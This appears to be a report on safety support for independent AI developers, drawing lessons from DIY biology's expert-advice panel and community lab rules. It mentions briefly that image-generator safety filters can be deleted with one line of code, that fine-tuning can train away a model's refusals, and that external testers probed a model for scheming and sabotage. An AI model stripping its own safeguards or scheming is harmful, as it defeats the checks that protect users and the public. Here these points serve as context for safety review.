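# Safety advice for independent AI developers: what community biology shows

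## What independent AI developers do, and what help they lack

An independent AI developer is a person who builds, modifies or releases an AI system without an employer or institution that reviews its safety. Some are hobbyists, and others are students or professional programmers with their own projects. Most of what they make couldn't hurt anyone. But a few now work with powerful models, meaning models, or agents built on them, that could seriously harm people other than the user if they were misused or malfunctioned. A company that releases such a model can assign staff to work out what might go wrong, while an independent developer has to do this alone or find somebody willing to help.

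The models these developers work on are stored as large files of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model does its task well. Anyone with the file and a big enough computer can run the model. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models to themselves and sell access over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Releasing a model or agent means making it available to others, either as a download or as a service. An owner can alter or shut down a service, but nobody can recall a file that others have copied. Safeguards in the accompanying code may not last long. Users could disable the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, by deleting a single line of code, according to *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange,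 Alexanian and colleagues, 2023).

Hugging Face (2026), which runs the best-known website for sharing models, reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025, with users increasingly publishing their own modified models. It is hard to say how much of this comes from people working alone. In one breakdown of the site's downloads, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) puts the share of unaffiliated users at 38.7%, ahead of the United States at 27.5%, but some of these users may have employers their accounts don't name. About half of the models on the site had fewer than 200 downloads, though a dangerous model could do harm even if only one person downloaded it.

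### Three kinds of developer

The easiest way for independent developers to start is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen data to change what it does. *Qwen3.5-9B Fine-Tuned (GGUF & LoRA)*, posted on Hugging Face by what appears to be a personal account, qwertt2005, describes a typical project. The developer fine-tuned a nine-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that people can rent by the hour. The 159,082 training examples included 50,000 conversations, 49,999 mathematics problems with worked reasoning and 19,995 samples of web text.

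The "LoRA" in the title is short for low-rank adaptation, a technique that makes such work affordable. A model stores its weights in large tables. The developer leaves a table *W* unchanged and trains two thin tables, *B* and *A*, and the model then computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* measures 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin tables are 16 wide, the developer trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1% as many.

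Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* notes that fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe, depending on what the developer intends and how well they carry it out. Partnership on AI is a non-profit coalition of companies and civil-society groups, and the document came out of a workshop it held with GitHub in 2024. Safety also depends on the model the developer starts with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive-hacking or hazardous-biology tasks. A developer who builds on such a model can't rely on it to refuse requests in those areas, and may not know this.

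Other developers train a small specialised model from scratch. The example that most directly worries safety researchers is biological design tools, which learn from biological data and can help design new proteins or other biological agents. Moulange and colleagues calculated the cost of training one of these, RoseTTAFold, a widely used open-source program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It has 130 million parameters and took four weeks to train on eight graphics chips, which would have cost about $10,000 to rent in September 2023. GPT-4, the leading language model of that year, reportedly cost $63 million. RoseTTAFold was built by academics rather than a lone developer, and many tools of this type come from university and start-up laboratories, but one person could afford $10,000. Rules that apply only to very large training runs would not cover such work. RoseTTAFold used roughly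 270 times less computation than the reporting threshold for biological models in a 2023 US executive order, since revoked.

A design can't harm anyone until someone makes it in a laboratory, which remains difficult. Moulange and colleagues knew of no recorded case of harm when they wrote, and expected misuse to come first from well-resourced groups such as state weapons programmes.

An agent is a program that gives a model tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line, and lets it take many steps towards a goal. The builder of an agent may never handle a model's weights, and can instead pay a company for each call to its model. Many users of OpenClaw, an assistant that the programmer Peter Steinberger started as a personal project, do this. The company can monitor the calls and close the account, but it knows much less about what the builder has connected to the agent, and much of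 the danger comes from those connections. A foolish letter does little damage if a model only drafts it in a chat window, but a model with a mailbox and no confirmation step can send it to a thousand people.

In practice these activities overlap. The Hugging Face page for qwertt2005's model includes ready-made commands for running it locally inside an agent, and when someone uses them, no model company monitors the calls.

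For all three kinds of developer, Partnership on AI distinguishes misuse, which is intentional, from reckless use, which comes from misguided or uninformed action. Somebody who means harm has no reason to ask whether a release is safe, so an advice service has to be useful to people who are uninformed or hasty. It is unclear how much of the total risk these people account for, and much of the disagreement over voluntary support depends on the answer.

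### What one person can now hold

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the lag grows daily until someone releases a better open model. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true lag is longer.

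Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones are somewhat larger for hacking skills, which bear more directly on harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they matched closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap has narrowed since 2025, when it was six to ten months for most of the year, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In October 2026, *Data Insights*, from the research group Epoch AI, put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. On a broader index of ability, Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months since January.

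In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security flaws, across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. Anthropic at first gave the model only to a small group of trusted organisations. If downloadable models lag by six to seven months, they would have similar skills by about November 2026, and no one could then control who gets them.

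A developer who can download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, the model takes up 1.5 terabytes. The Nvidia RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so one copy would need nearly fifty cards. The models a person can run at home are smaller and older. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single card of that type, which then cost under $2,500, could run models equal to the best of six to twelve months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests.

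Rented machines make it much easier for independent developers to work with large models. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a service from the American company Thinking Machines that lets a developer fine-tune large open models, including one with 235 billion parameters, with a few simple commands while the company manages the hardware. Most individuals used to lack the money and engineering skill to work with models of that size. Both barriers are now low, and neither ever depended on whether the person had thought about safety.

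### What a laboratory does before an open release

In July 2026 the same company, Thinking Machines, published *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, an account of how it decided to release the weights of two language models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company is describing its own conduct. Neither model was among the most capable of its day, so a laboratory with a stronger one would have more to do. The paper still shows what institutional review consists of and how much of it one person could copy.

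Comparable open models already existed, so the company first asked whether publishing Inkling would add material risk beyond theirs. It also considered whether the model's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, might make some harmful capability easier to obtain. A developer who fine-tunes a model alone can do part of this assessment by comparing the new model with the original. But someone who has trained a novel biological tool, or connected an agent to bank accounts, may have nothing to compare it with.

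Then came evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Thinking Machines ran three sets:

- tests of dangerous knowledge in chemistry, biology, radiological and nuclear matters and hacking, and of whether the model could put that knowledge to use in realistic settings;
- a broad set of harmful requests, including some in which the model acted as an agent with tools;
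- harmful prompts in text, images and audio, across 17 languages, each paired with a harmless look-alike to catch a model that refuses too much.

On all three, the results were similar to those of other open-weight models. An independent developer can do some of this testing, because researchers publish many test sets and a small model can finish one overnight. Realistic settings are harder to build. Interpreting the results is harder still, because someone who knows no virology can't tell whether an answer about viruses is dangerous or just wrong.

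Independent developers can rarely get outside testing. Thinking Machines gave four organisations early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules on misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous scientific and hacking skills, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. An unknown developer has no such relationships with testers and seldom has the money to hire them. Partnership on AI describes this kind of adversarial testing as resource-intensive even for companies that train large models, and says it may not cover every possible misuse.

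The company also fine-tuned Inkling to bring out its worst-case abilities. Anyone who downloads a model can train away its refusals, so testing the version that still refuses shows little about what a hostile user will have. A lone fine-tuner has the technical skill to attempt this, at least on a small model. But it would be odd to recommend the exercise to a beginner, because it means deliberately making the most dangerous version of one's own work with no colleague to judge whether the training data are suitable or check that the resulting model is deleted.

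Half of the inquiry involved testing the model. The other half examined what the company calls the ecosystem, including whether organisations that might be attacked can patch their systems early or catch an attack in progress, and whether defensive research has kept up. A lone developer cannot seriously assess the ecosystem, because doing so requires contacts among defenders and a model they consider worth their time.

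The last step is staged release. A company can first give a limited group access to the model over the internet, then open it to the public under monitoring, and only then release the weights, with hosted fine-tuning as a stage in between. The early stages let defenders find and fix weaknesses, and let the company see how people try to misuse the model while it can still cut them off. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes one such release. On 5 November the company offered the new model through its own service with closed weights, and promised the weights for the following week, once outside testing was complete. An independent developer can copy this in part, by showing a model to a few people first or by using a commercial host. Vetting applicants and reading logs for signs of abuse takes several people, but anyone can delay a release with little difficulty.

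Even Thinking Machines leaves open what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next, and what change should halt the process. An adviser to independent developers therefore has to judge case by case, because the professionals have not settled on rules. The help offered so far mostly serves people other than these developers. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), for instance, offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research on open-weight models. This is useful to somebody studying risk, but much less useful to somebody with a finished model who wants to know whether to publish it.

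### The comparison with DIY biology

Biologists faced a version of this problem earlier. In about 2008, enthusiasts began to organise experiments outside universities, companies and other formal institutions, an activity known as DIY biology. Second-hand equipment and mail-order DNA had become cheap enough for amateurs, and some of them set up community labs, which are open to the public and usually run by volunteers. Their work raised questions of biosafety, which concerns preventing accidental harm from biological work rather than deliberate misuse. Community labs have generally kept to biosafety level 1 (BSL-1), the lowest of four containment levels. It covers organisms not known to cause disease in healthy adults, such as baker's yeast and weakened laboratory strains of *E. coli*, which researchers can handle on an open bench with ordinary precautions.

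In a university or company, an institutional biosafety committee would have reviewed an amateur's experiment before it began. The researcher describes the organism, the genes to insert and the planned precautions. The committee judges the risk, sets the containment level, checks that the rooms and training are adequate, and then approves the work, asks for changes or refuses. Researchers also report accidents to it. The US National Institutes of Health has long required institutions that take its money for genetic engineering research to have such a committee, with at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. A person working in a garage has no committee, and usually no funder to require one.

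This report compares independent AI development with DIY biology because in both fields, capable tools became cheap outside the institutions that review their use. The fields differ in important ways, notably in how fast a mistake can spread, but DIY biologists have well over a decade of experience with substitutes for a review committee, and independent AI developers have very little.

People have drawn on that experience to support five views of what would work. Supporters of expert advice think most developers want to be careful and would ask for help if it were quick and free. Supporters of shared workplaces and community rules think people learn safe habits mainly from the peers they work beside. Those who would tie advice to money, hosting or computing power argue that developers take safety steps more reliably when something they need depends on it. Advocates of a public agency believe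 only government can supply the expertise, confidential knowledge and steady funding. Sceptics reply that voluntary support of any kind is too weak, because the people most likely to cause harm can ignore it.

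## The case for free expert advice on request

The case for free advice rests on the belief that most amateurs want to work safely, and that when they take a foolish risk, it is usually because they don't know something an expert could tell them in a few minutes. A university biologist who is unsure what protective gear an experiment requires can ask the biosafety officer, but an amateur working in a spare room has nobody to ask. If the problem is the lack of an adviser, the obvious remedy is to provide one who charges nothing and has no power to punish.

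The amateur biology network DIYbio.org launched a service called Ask a Biosafety Expert in January 2013. In *Is it safe to dump this down the drain?* (2013), a newspaper report on the launch, the network's co-founder Jason Bobe pictured the typical user as someone with a home workshop and a worry about a nitrogen tank or ventilation. He was less concerned about people growing a pathogen in the basement by mistake. Ted Myatt, one of the first three advisers, ran research compliance at the University of Rhode Island and thought chemicals were perhaps the greatest worry. An amateur might not know how to store one or what it could do to bare skin, and the person hurt would usually be the amateur. On deliberate harm, Myatt called amateur biology "an awfully difficult way to do something bad". He expected many questions about waste, such as whether to bleach a culture before pouring it down the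 drain.

Research on amateurs' motives mostly supports this. Wexler, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science*, studied an online platform where amateurs worked on tests and treatments during the pandemic. They read about 1,300 pages of messages and other material and interviewed 31 people. Like several earlier researchers, they concluded that most DIY biologists value safety and try to practise it. The first survey of the community, the Wilson Center's *Seven Myths and Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology*, found that amateurs were far more innocuous than news reports suggested. Such studies can only reach people willing to talk to researchers, so they provide little evidence about a secretive or careless minority.

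Supporters also think it matters that the adviser has no authority. An official who can stop a project gives people a reason to hide it or to describe it in the most flattering way. According to earlier research that Wexler and colleagues cite, DIY biologists are most open to oversight that is voluntary and run by their own community. iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer living cells, took a similar approach. Its *Safety Hub* (2014) invited any team member to email a safety question at any time and promised that no team would suffer for asking.

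None of this is meant to reach people who want to cause harm. Todd Kuiken, who developed Ask a Biosafety Expert with Bobe, conceded in a 2016 *Nature* article that community norms would have little effect on them. He added that such a person could just as easily be working in a government or university laboratory. *Scientific American* reprinted the article as *Should We Fear DIY Biologists' Use of Cutting-Edge Gene-Editing Technology?*

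### How Ask a Biosafety Expert worked

Kuiken worked at the Woodrow Wilson Center, a research organisation in Washington. Its Synthetic Biology Project paid for the service, with further money from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. In 2011 Kuiken and Bobe had brought amateur groups together in Europe and the United States to write codes of ethics. *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* (Mehlman, Conlon and Pearlman, 2023) points out that the only safety guidance in both codes was "Adopt safe practices". Amateurs still needed someone to tell them what those practices were.

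The service opened on 17 January 2013. Bobe (2013), in *Ask a Biosafety Expert*, told DIYbio.org's mailing list that it had taken more than a year to put together, and that he had no idea how many questions would come in or how many the three volunteers could answer each month. *How It Works*, a page on the organisation's website, sets out the procedure:

1. An amateur submitted a question through an online form. Giving a name or email address was optional. After a user complained in 2014 that people could still be identified, DIYbio.org warned that it could not guarantee anonymity.
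2. The question went to the whole panel of volunteer experts.
3. Some members of the panel wrote an answer. They chose which questions to take, and did not promise to answer all of them.
4. Once the answer was approved, DIYbio.org published it and emailed the person who had asked.

The email in the last step seems to have been an afterthought. In July 2013 a user complained on the mailing list that they had asked a question at the launch and heard nothing. A few minutes later the user found the answer on the website, behind a "see more" link. The next day Bobe promised that DIYbio.org would email people when their answers appeared. Another regular on the list then admitted missing the link for a long time too. The service was working, but for half a year it had looked abandoned to some of the people most interested in it because the link was badly placed.

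Publishing the answers was central to the plan. Bobe wanted the site to become a "knowledge base", according to The Lab World Group's *Biohacker Hotline, Does it Really Exist?*, a repost of a 2013 article by Matt Niederhuber. An answer about disinfecting a workbench would then also help other people with workbenches, including those too shy to ask. The disadvantage was that people with confidential projects had to describe them in terms they could make public, or go without advice.

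The volunteers were well qualified. DIYbio.org's history of the service, also called *Ask a Biosafety Expert*, describes university biosafety officers and members of institutional biosafety committees. One adviser helped manage biological risk at Northwestern University. Three had official duties in their universities' programmes for the pathogens and toxins that the US government controls most tightly. People in such roles would have reviewed the amateurs' work if the amateurs had worked at a university.

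### What the advice was like

The first answer appeared on 28 January 2013, eleven days after the launch. It addressed one of three questions that Bobe had asked BioCurious, a community lab near San Francisco, to send in to get things started. Some members had built a bioprinter, a machine that deposits living cells on a surface much as an inkjet printer deposits ink, and wanted to print mammalian tissue. The lab had refused because it could not be sure that such cells were free of human pathogens and would stay that way. It would have wanted to treat the work as biosafety level 2, but its rooms could support only level 1. The lab suggested invertebrate cells, but the group said these would not work and proposed cells from amphibians or reptiles instead. The person who wrote to the panel saw no reason why these would be unsafe, but had never done such work and did not feel able to decide.

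The reply, which Bobe's thread preserves in full, first said that the lab could do the work safely at biosafety level 1, because amphibian and reptile cells are less likely than mammalian ones to carry human pathogens. The adviser then warned of a risk the lab had not mentioned, that members could catch fungal or bacterial skin infections if they took cells from live animals instead of buying them from a supplier. The adviser cited a medical paper on this and recommended gloves, especially for anyone with broken skin, and washing hands afterwards.

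The reply ended with unrequested instructions for cleaning the printer. The group should mix one part household bleach with nine parts water, avoiding scented and "splashless" bleach, keep the surfaces wet for at least ten minutes, and then rinse thoroughly, because bleach can corrode metal parts. Members could do this with supplies from a supermarket. The two-paragraph reply settled a disagreement that the lab could not settle by itself.

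BioCurious had made this easy by rejecting the most dangerous version of the project and knowing exactly which cells and which machine it had in mind. It also wrote before anyone had begun, since a member told the mailing list that the lab was not working with animal cells of any kind. The service got BioCurious to think the experiment through to the end before starting it, as Bobe had hoped it would.

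The lab's second question, about modifying plants, was just as specific. In its reply, reproduced in *Transforming and Transfecting Plants (Feb 2013)* (Bobe, 2013), the panel adapted professional practice to amateur equipment. Research laboratories usually kill genetically modified plants in an autoclave, a pressurised steam steriliser. For a lab without one, the panel suggested a heated box of the kind greenhouses use to sterilise soil, or letting the plants dry out without water, provided they had no seeds. The lab also planned to use a gene gun, which fires DNA-coated particles into tissue. The panel warned that the gun could damage hearing and that the gas cylinders needed strapping to a bench or wall. It could not say what would happen if the particles hit somebody's hand, because the lab had not said which gene it would use.

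Sometimes the experts advised people not to go ahead. When someone asked about installing a nitrogen tank in a small, unventilated lab, the experts calculated that a tank failure would lower oxygen to just 0.5 percent above the level that could kill or incapacitate a person, so they advised against it. The Lab World Group also describes someone who had been culturing faecal samples in a bedroom and asked whether to worry about the fungus growing on them. The experts replied that both the fungus and the bacteria could be infectious or toxic. One request, apparently from a high-school student who wanted to work with HIV, looked like an attempt to bait the service. Kuiken and Bobe tried to follow up, got no reply, and eventually advised against the project and told the student to talk to a teacher.

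Vaguer questions got weaker answers. In *What requirements should I have to conduct safe and harmless experiments?* (2014), a newcomer wanted an expert's advice before reading or attempting anything dangerous. Supporters of free advice have exactly this person in mind. But the newcomer named no experiment, so the adviser could only recommend harmless organisms, list standard precautions and offer to say more once there was a plan.

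In a third case, an expert caught a mistake but gave advice that could be misread. *How do I make my lab BSL-1 compliant?* (2014) is a request for a biosafety level 1 checklist from someone who was sure that compliance couldn't be hard for "simple" work, which included growing bacteria from the environment. The adviser saw a risk in this because soil can contain *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which laboratories generally handle at level 2, and the anthrax bacterium, which is a federal crime to possess in the United States without registration. Someone who cultures soil may multiply either without knowing it. No level 1 checklist would have revealed this, because the mistake was assuming that the work belonged at level 1. Yet the adviser then gave nearly the same list of precautions that the newcomer received, and ended by saying that anyone who followed it "should be fine". A hurried reader could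 easily have taken that as permission to culture the soil.

An AI adviser could give answers like the one about the bioprinter. Suppose a developer has built an agent that handles email and asks whether to publish it with automatic sending switched on. A good adviser would say no, explain that the agent could misread one instruction and email everyone in a user's address book before the user noticed, and suggest a version that drafts messages and sends each one only after the user confirms it. A developer who asks only whether a model is "safe" would get a general list, as the newcomer did. The biosafety panel could also look up an organism in official manuals and databases that sort microbes by risk and give precautions for each level, but AI advisers don't yet have an agreed equivalent for models and agents.

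### Growth, silence and closure

The three original advisers soon fell behind. In July 2013 Bobe reported a small backlog and said that much of the first six months had gone on administration, protocols and automation. That October he spoke at the annual conference of the American Biological Safety Association, the professional body for biosafety officers, hoping to recruit 8 to 12 more volunteers. About a dozen came forward. By February 2014 the panel had grown from 3 experts to 14, and in their first few days together they drafted answers to two questions. On 25 March Bobe announced that the service had answered six questions in the previous few weeks and had cleared much of the backlog.

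This was an improvement for a volunteer scheme, although the number of answers was still small for fourteen professionals. Surviving pages and reports from the time show about six published answers in 2013, and the larger panel had matched that number within weeks.

With the backlog mostly gone, the service began to run short of questions. In June DIYbio.org offered American community labs a free kit with a poster and a fridge magnet advertising the panel. On 15 August Ferguson (2014), in *Weekly news*, told readers that the inbox was "looking a little quiet" and asked them to write in. About a dozen kits were still available at the end of October (Bobe, 2014, *Free biosafety advice kits for community labs*). The record doesn't show whether amateurs had few questions left, had forgotten about the service, or had given up on getting a quick reply.

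Accounts differ on how long the service lasted. Wexler and colleagues date it to 2013–2014, but they do so in a passage about the Wilson Center's funding, so they may mean the years of the grant. According to DIYbio.org's *Safety* page, it "ran for several years". The panel was inviting questions in late October 2014, and in a March 2016 article Kuiken still described the service as a place where community labs could get advice. In January 2017 a user trying to ask a question found that the site would not load, and Bobe promised to look into it. The panel probably stopped answering questions within two or three years of October 2014, perhaps well before the website went down.

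No total of questions received has been published, so nobody can work out what share the panel answered. At least twelve answers had appeared by the end of March 2014, including the six that Bobe announced that month, and the true number may be much higher. DIYbio.org did not publish any follow-up on whether people took the advice. The case for the service therefore rests on the quality of the answers, which anyone can read, and not on any measured effect on safety.

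Mehlman and colleagues attribute the closure to the cost of liability insurance. The undated closure notice, *Ask a Biosafety Expert*, gives no reason but invites foundations interested in funding a similar programme to get in touch. It advises anyone with a question to look for "a sympathetic biosafety professional" at a local university or through a professional association, which is roughly what an amateur would have had to do before 2013. Ten years after the launch, Mehlman and colleagues could name no replacement available to people experimenting alone except the online platform that Wexler's group had studied, where members could still ask one another questions.

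### What users wanted changed

Within a day of the launch, members of the mailing list were asking why the service needed a separate website. Nathan McCorkle thought the experts should have joined the list, which already had plenty of users and came up in web searches. Bryan Bishop agreed, arguing that safety "isn't something to tack on". People on the list already answered one another's safety questions, and experts could correct them when they were wrong. Bobe replied that it was too much to ask a few volunteers to read through mostly irrelevant messages, and compared it to asking a doctor to skim all his email for signs of illness. He settled on a compromise in which the experts answered selected questions and he reposted the answers to the list for discussion.

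An exchange in August 2014 gives some support to each side. A list member who planned to make bees resistant to viruses worried that ordering the necessary DNA would lead to being blacklisted, because suppliers screen orders for sequences from pathogens. A DIYbio.org volunteer directed the member to the expert panel. Within about ten hours, another list member had explained how to check the sequence against a public database for close matches to human pathogens. The panel's first answer had taken eleven days, and some people had waited months. But the list offered no assurance that the person replying knew the subject. In this case the advice seems to have been sound, and the member who asked had already run the check.

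In April 2013 another user asked, in Spanish, whether people could submit questions in other languages. Bobe hoped to allow this and to have the published answers translated, but there is no sign that it happened. The gap matters more for AI, because developers all over the world publish models on the same websites, where anyone can download them. An English-only service would miss many of these developers.

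In May 2014, David Rozak made the most ambitious suggestion, asking whether the service could grow into something like an institutional biosafety committee for amateurs and iGEM teams. Such a committee looks at the whole experiment, including hazards the researcher didn't think to mention. The amateur who sent the soil question, for example, asked for a checklist, and the danger came to light only because the question happened to include a few words about the planned work. Kuiken wrote in his 2016 article that the panels reviewed project proposals and flagged safety problems, but the published procedure describes only answers to questions, so any such reviews were probably informal.

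Mehlman and colleagues later developed a version of Rozak's idea. They propose a community review board, modelled on Ask a Biosafety Expert, to which lone experimenters could submit entire projects. Submission would be voluntary and, if the experimenter wished, confidential. The reviewers would be volunteers, preferably with professional biosafety credentials, and amateurs might vote on the candidates so that the community would accept them. An experimenter who followed the board's advice could cite this in court if something went wrong. They suggest that judges would ideally presume the experimenter had acted reasonably, unless the injured person could show that the experimenter had departed from the reviewed plan.

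This would keep the appeal of free advice and give people a selfish reason to ask for it, but it would also make much more work for the volunteers. A panel that took weeks to answer six questions, some of them about clothing and handwashing, would have needed far longer to review six complete projects. A full review of an AI release might mean running the model and examining its training data as well as reading a description.

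### Advice services for AI

At least two services have offered expert advice on AI safety in a similar way, but mainly to people inside the large companies. The non-profit OAISIS launched one of them, Third Opinion, in 2024 for AI professionals who have seen something worrying at work and want to know whether they are right to worry. Many have signed confidentiality agreements that prevent them from discussing it freely with outsiders, and asking a colleague may be awkward.

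The employee sends a question anonymously through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and leaves out confidential details. They might ask, for example, which terms are normal in a departing employee's contract and which would be unacceptable or illegal. OAISIS helps word the question and agrees with the employee on which experts to approach. The experts must promise confidentiality before they see the question. If there is time and everyone consents, several experts can answer separately, compare their answers and revise them. OAISIS deletes the conversation 21 days after the case ends, or sooner on request. The service is free, and the employee doesn't have to act on the answer.

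OAISIS asks people to check, before submitting a question, that it concerns the development or deployment of a frontier model (one of the most advanced) and that they fear their organisation may be acting against the public interest. A hobbyist with a fine-tuned model has no such organisation and probably no frontier model. OAISIS encourages people who are unsure to write in anyway, so it might not turn a hobbyist away, but it did not design the service for them.

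The other service came from AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks what AI companies do about safety. In *Safety consultations for AI lab employees*, Stein-Perlman offered confidential calls to staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI and Meta AI, and to people about to join one of them. The calls covered the companies' policies, commitments and conduct. Potential whistleblowers could also get introductions to former employees, employment lawyers and communications advisers. Anyone else could request a call, but Stein-Perlman did not promise to take it. An independent developer who got one would have needed advice on whether to release a particular model, and Stein-Perlman specialised in company behaviour.

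Stein-Perlman called the service experimental and promised it would run for at least a month. It is unclear whether either service still takes questions, or whether anyone runs an equivalent for independent developers.

A free advice service for independent AI developers could find an expert for each case, as Third Opinion does, and make the answers public, as the DIY biology panel did. A standing panel suited DIY biology because so many of the questions were about bleach, gloves and waste, which any biosafety officer understands. Questions about AI are likely to range more widely, from protein design to agents with access to bank accounts, so choosing an expert for each would suit them better. Third Opinion's answers stay private, however, so each one helps only the person who asked. The biosafety panel's answers were public, so a hobbyist wondering about a soil sample could read what it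 had told somebody else.

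## The case for shared workplaces and community rules

An advice service can only help people who realise they have a question. The amateur who asked the expert panel for a level 1 checklist did not know that culturing soil bacteria was a problem. In a shared laboratory, somebody at the next bench might have seen the plates and asked what was growing on them. Supporters of community labs think people learn safe habits by working beside others who train them, notice what they are doing and correct them. On this view, a good community prevents more harm than an advice service.

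Much laboratory skill is also hard to convey fully in writing. In *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) stress the importance of this tacit knowledge, which people pick up by watching and doing. One of their examples is MadLab, a community lab in Manchester, whose members tested a home-made machine for copying DNA. The hardest part was getting the samples into a gel with a micropipette, a hand-held tool for measuring tiny volumes, and the more experienced members said the technique had taken them weeks to learn. Jefferson and colleagues use such cases to argue that amateurs are much further from making a biological weapon than policy experts fear. These cases also support the argument for shared labs, because a beginner who spends weeks learning from other people can pick up their precautions along the way.

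### How community labs supervise their members

Genspace, in Brooklyn, was the first community lab to open in the United States. In December 2011 it recruited an outside advisory board from universities, government and industry, as Kuiken reported in *DIYbio*. The board answers safety questions, much as the DIYbio.org panel did. It also reviews whether certain projects are appropriate, checks that the lab follows the National Institutes of Health guidelines on genetic engineering, and helps members use fewer hazardous chemicals. Outsiders have less reason than fellow members to approve a friend's experiment without scrutiny. But they don't work in the lab, so they depend on it to tell them what is happening there.

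BioCurious, the lab that sent the expert panel its bioprinter question, reviews experiments in-house. By 2014, everyone who wanted to work in its wet lab, where members handle liquids and living material, had to attend a safety orientation, whatever their education or experience. The lab kept a list of approved organisms. If a member wanted to use anything else, a safety committee reviewed the request and could approve, change or reject the experiment. A list like this saves volunteers a lot of time because they can concentrate on unfamiliar cases.

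The lab's current rules look stricter. According to BioCurious' *FAQ's*, members must get the committee's approval for any personal project and pass a safety test before they start work. Anyone under 18 needs a parent, guardian or qualified mentor present, and that adult must pass the test too. People without their own project can join group projects for free, which lets beginners watch others first.

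The bioprinter case shows how a lab's own review can work with outside advice. The lab had recognised the hazard of printing mammalian cells, and the panel supplied the knowledge of alternatives that it lacked. BioCurious could then require its members to follow the advice, which the panel could not do.

Members also describe a less formal kind of supervision. For *Make your own laboratory* (2025), Eireiner interviewed 23 DIY biologists in Canada, Britain and Germany between 2020 and 2022. Canadians often argued that it would be difficult to do harm because members oversee and guide each other. One said that amateurs have to be part of the community to succeed, and that "other people know you". Another thought community labs were too small for the stupid mistakes and illegal acts that happen in universities. SynBioBeta's *Friendly, Open, Innovative* (2015) reports that most labs have one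 person in charge of purchasing, who would notice an odd order.

These are people vouching for their own community, and a few of the Canadians admitted they worried about lab visitors who knew little about safety. A committee also has authority only over its own premises, so BioCurious can keep an experiment out of its lab but can't stop the member from trying it in a garage. A refusal deters members mainly because a garage is a worse place to do biology.

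### From a three-word clause to a handbook

The movement's first written rules were short. In May 2011 delegates from five European countries met at the London School of Economics to draft a code of ethics, and in July people from six North American groups, including Genspace and BioCurious, drafted another in San Francisco. Both are on DIYbio.org's *Code of Ethics* page. The European code has ten principles and the American one has seven. Only the European code includes modesty ("Know you don't know everything") and a promise to be accountable for upholding the code, and only the American code includes tinkering. Both cover safety in the same three words, "Adopt safe practices". DIYbio.org has never formally revised either code.

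The short code doesn't teach practical skills such as sterilising a bench, but scattered groups could agree on it, and it gave labs a shared principle to cite when they turned down a project. The Baltimore Underground Science Space (BUGSS), a community lab, lists the code among its safety measures in *Community labs and DIY-Bio*. Its other measures include vetting members' projects and consulting trained biosafety officers, which probably do more for safety.

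Detailed guidance for community labs took longer. Jefferson and colleagues mention guidelines from DIYbio Europe in 2014, but three years later Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, was not aware of any guidance for such labs. Its *Genspace — DIYbio Labs Project* (2017) describes two grants, worth $706,750 over three years, to Todd Kuiken and to Genspace, whose executive director was Daniel Grushkin. The two men planned to visit many labs and record what experiments people were doing and what precautions they took. They would then place three early-career biosafety officers in three labs for a year. The officers would work out how to apply standard procedures in an amateur setting and write a manual that other labs could use.

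An on-site safety officer would have given amateurs almost the same support that university biologists get from an expert who sees their work and can answer questions in passing. But few community labs could pay for one out of membership fees.

Grushkin and Kuiken also raised money for a biosafety boot camp, which BUGSS hosted from 25 to 27 August 2019. The teachers were biosafety officers from ABSA, the professional association where Bobe had sought volunteers six years earlier. According to BUGSS's *Checking Ourselves Before Wrecking Ourselves* (2019), they told participants that there is never one perfect solution and encouraged each lab to develop practices that suited its needs. Participants came from labs around the world that usually communicated by phone and email, and they went home responsible for improving safety in their own spaces. The host's cheerful account does not include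 attendance figures or the number of labs that changed anything afterwards.

By 2020 Genspace was listing a *Community Bio Biosafety Handbook* on its website, very likely the manual that the grants were meant to produce. Individual labs also write their own rules. BUGSS (2025), for example, tells members in its safety manual to plan how they will dispose of waste before they begin any experiment. Myatt had expected amateurs to send the expert panel many questions about waste, but people have to recognize waste as a problem before they will ask an expert about it. A lab can give the instruction to every member, including those who would never have thought to ask, though someone still has to check that they follow it.

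### Too few people to do the supervising

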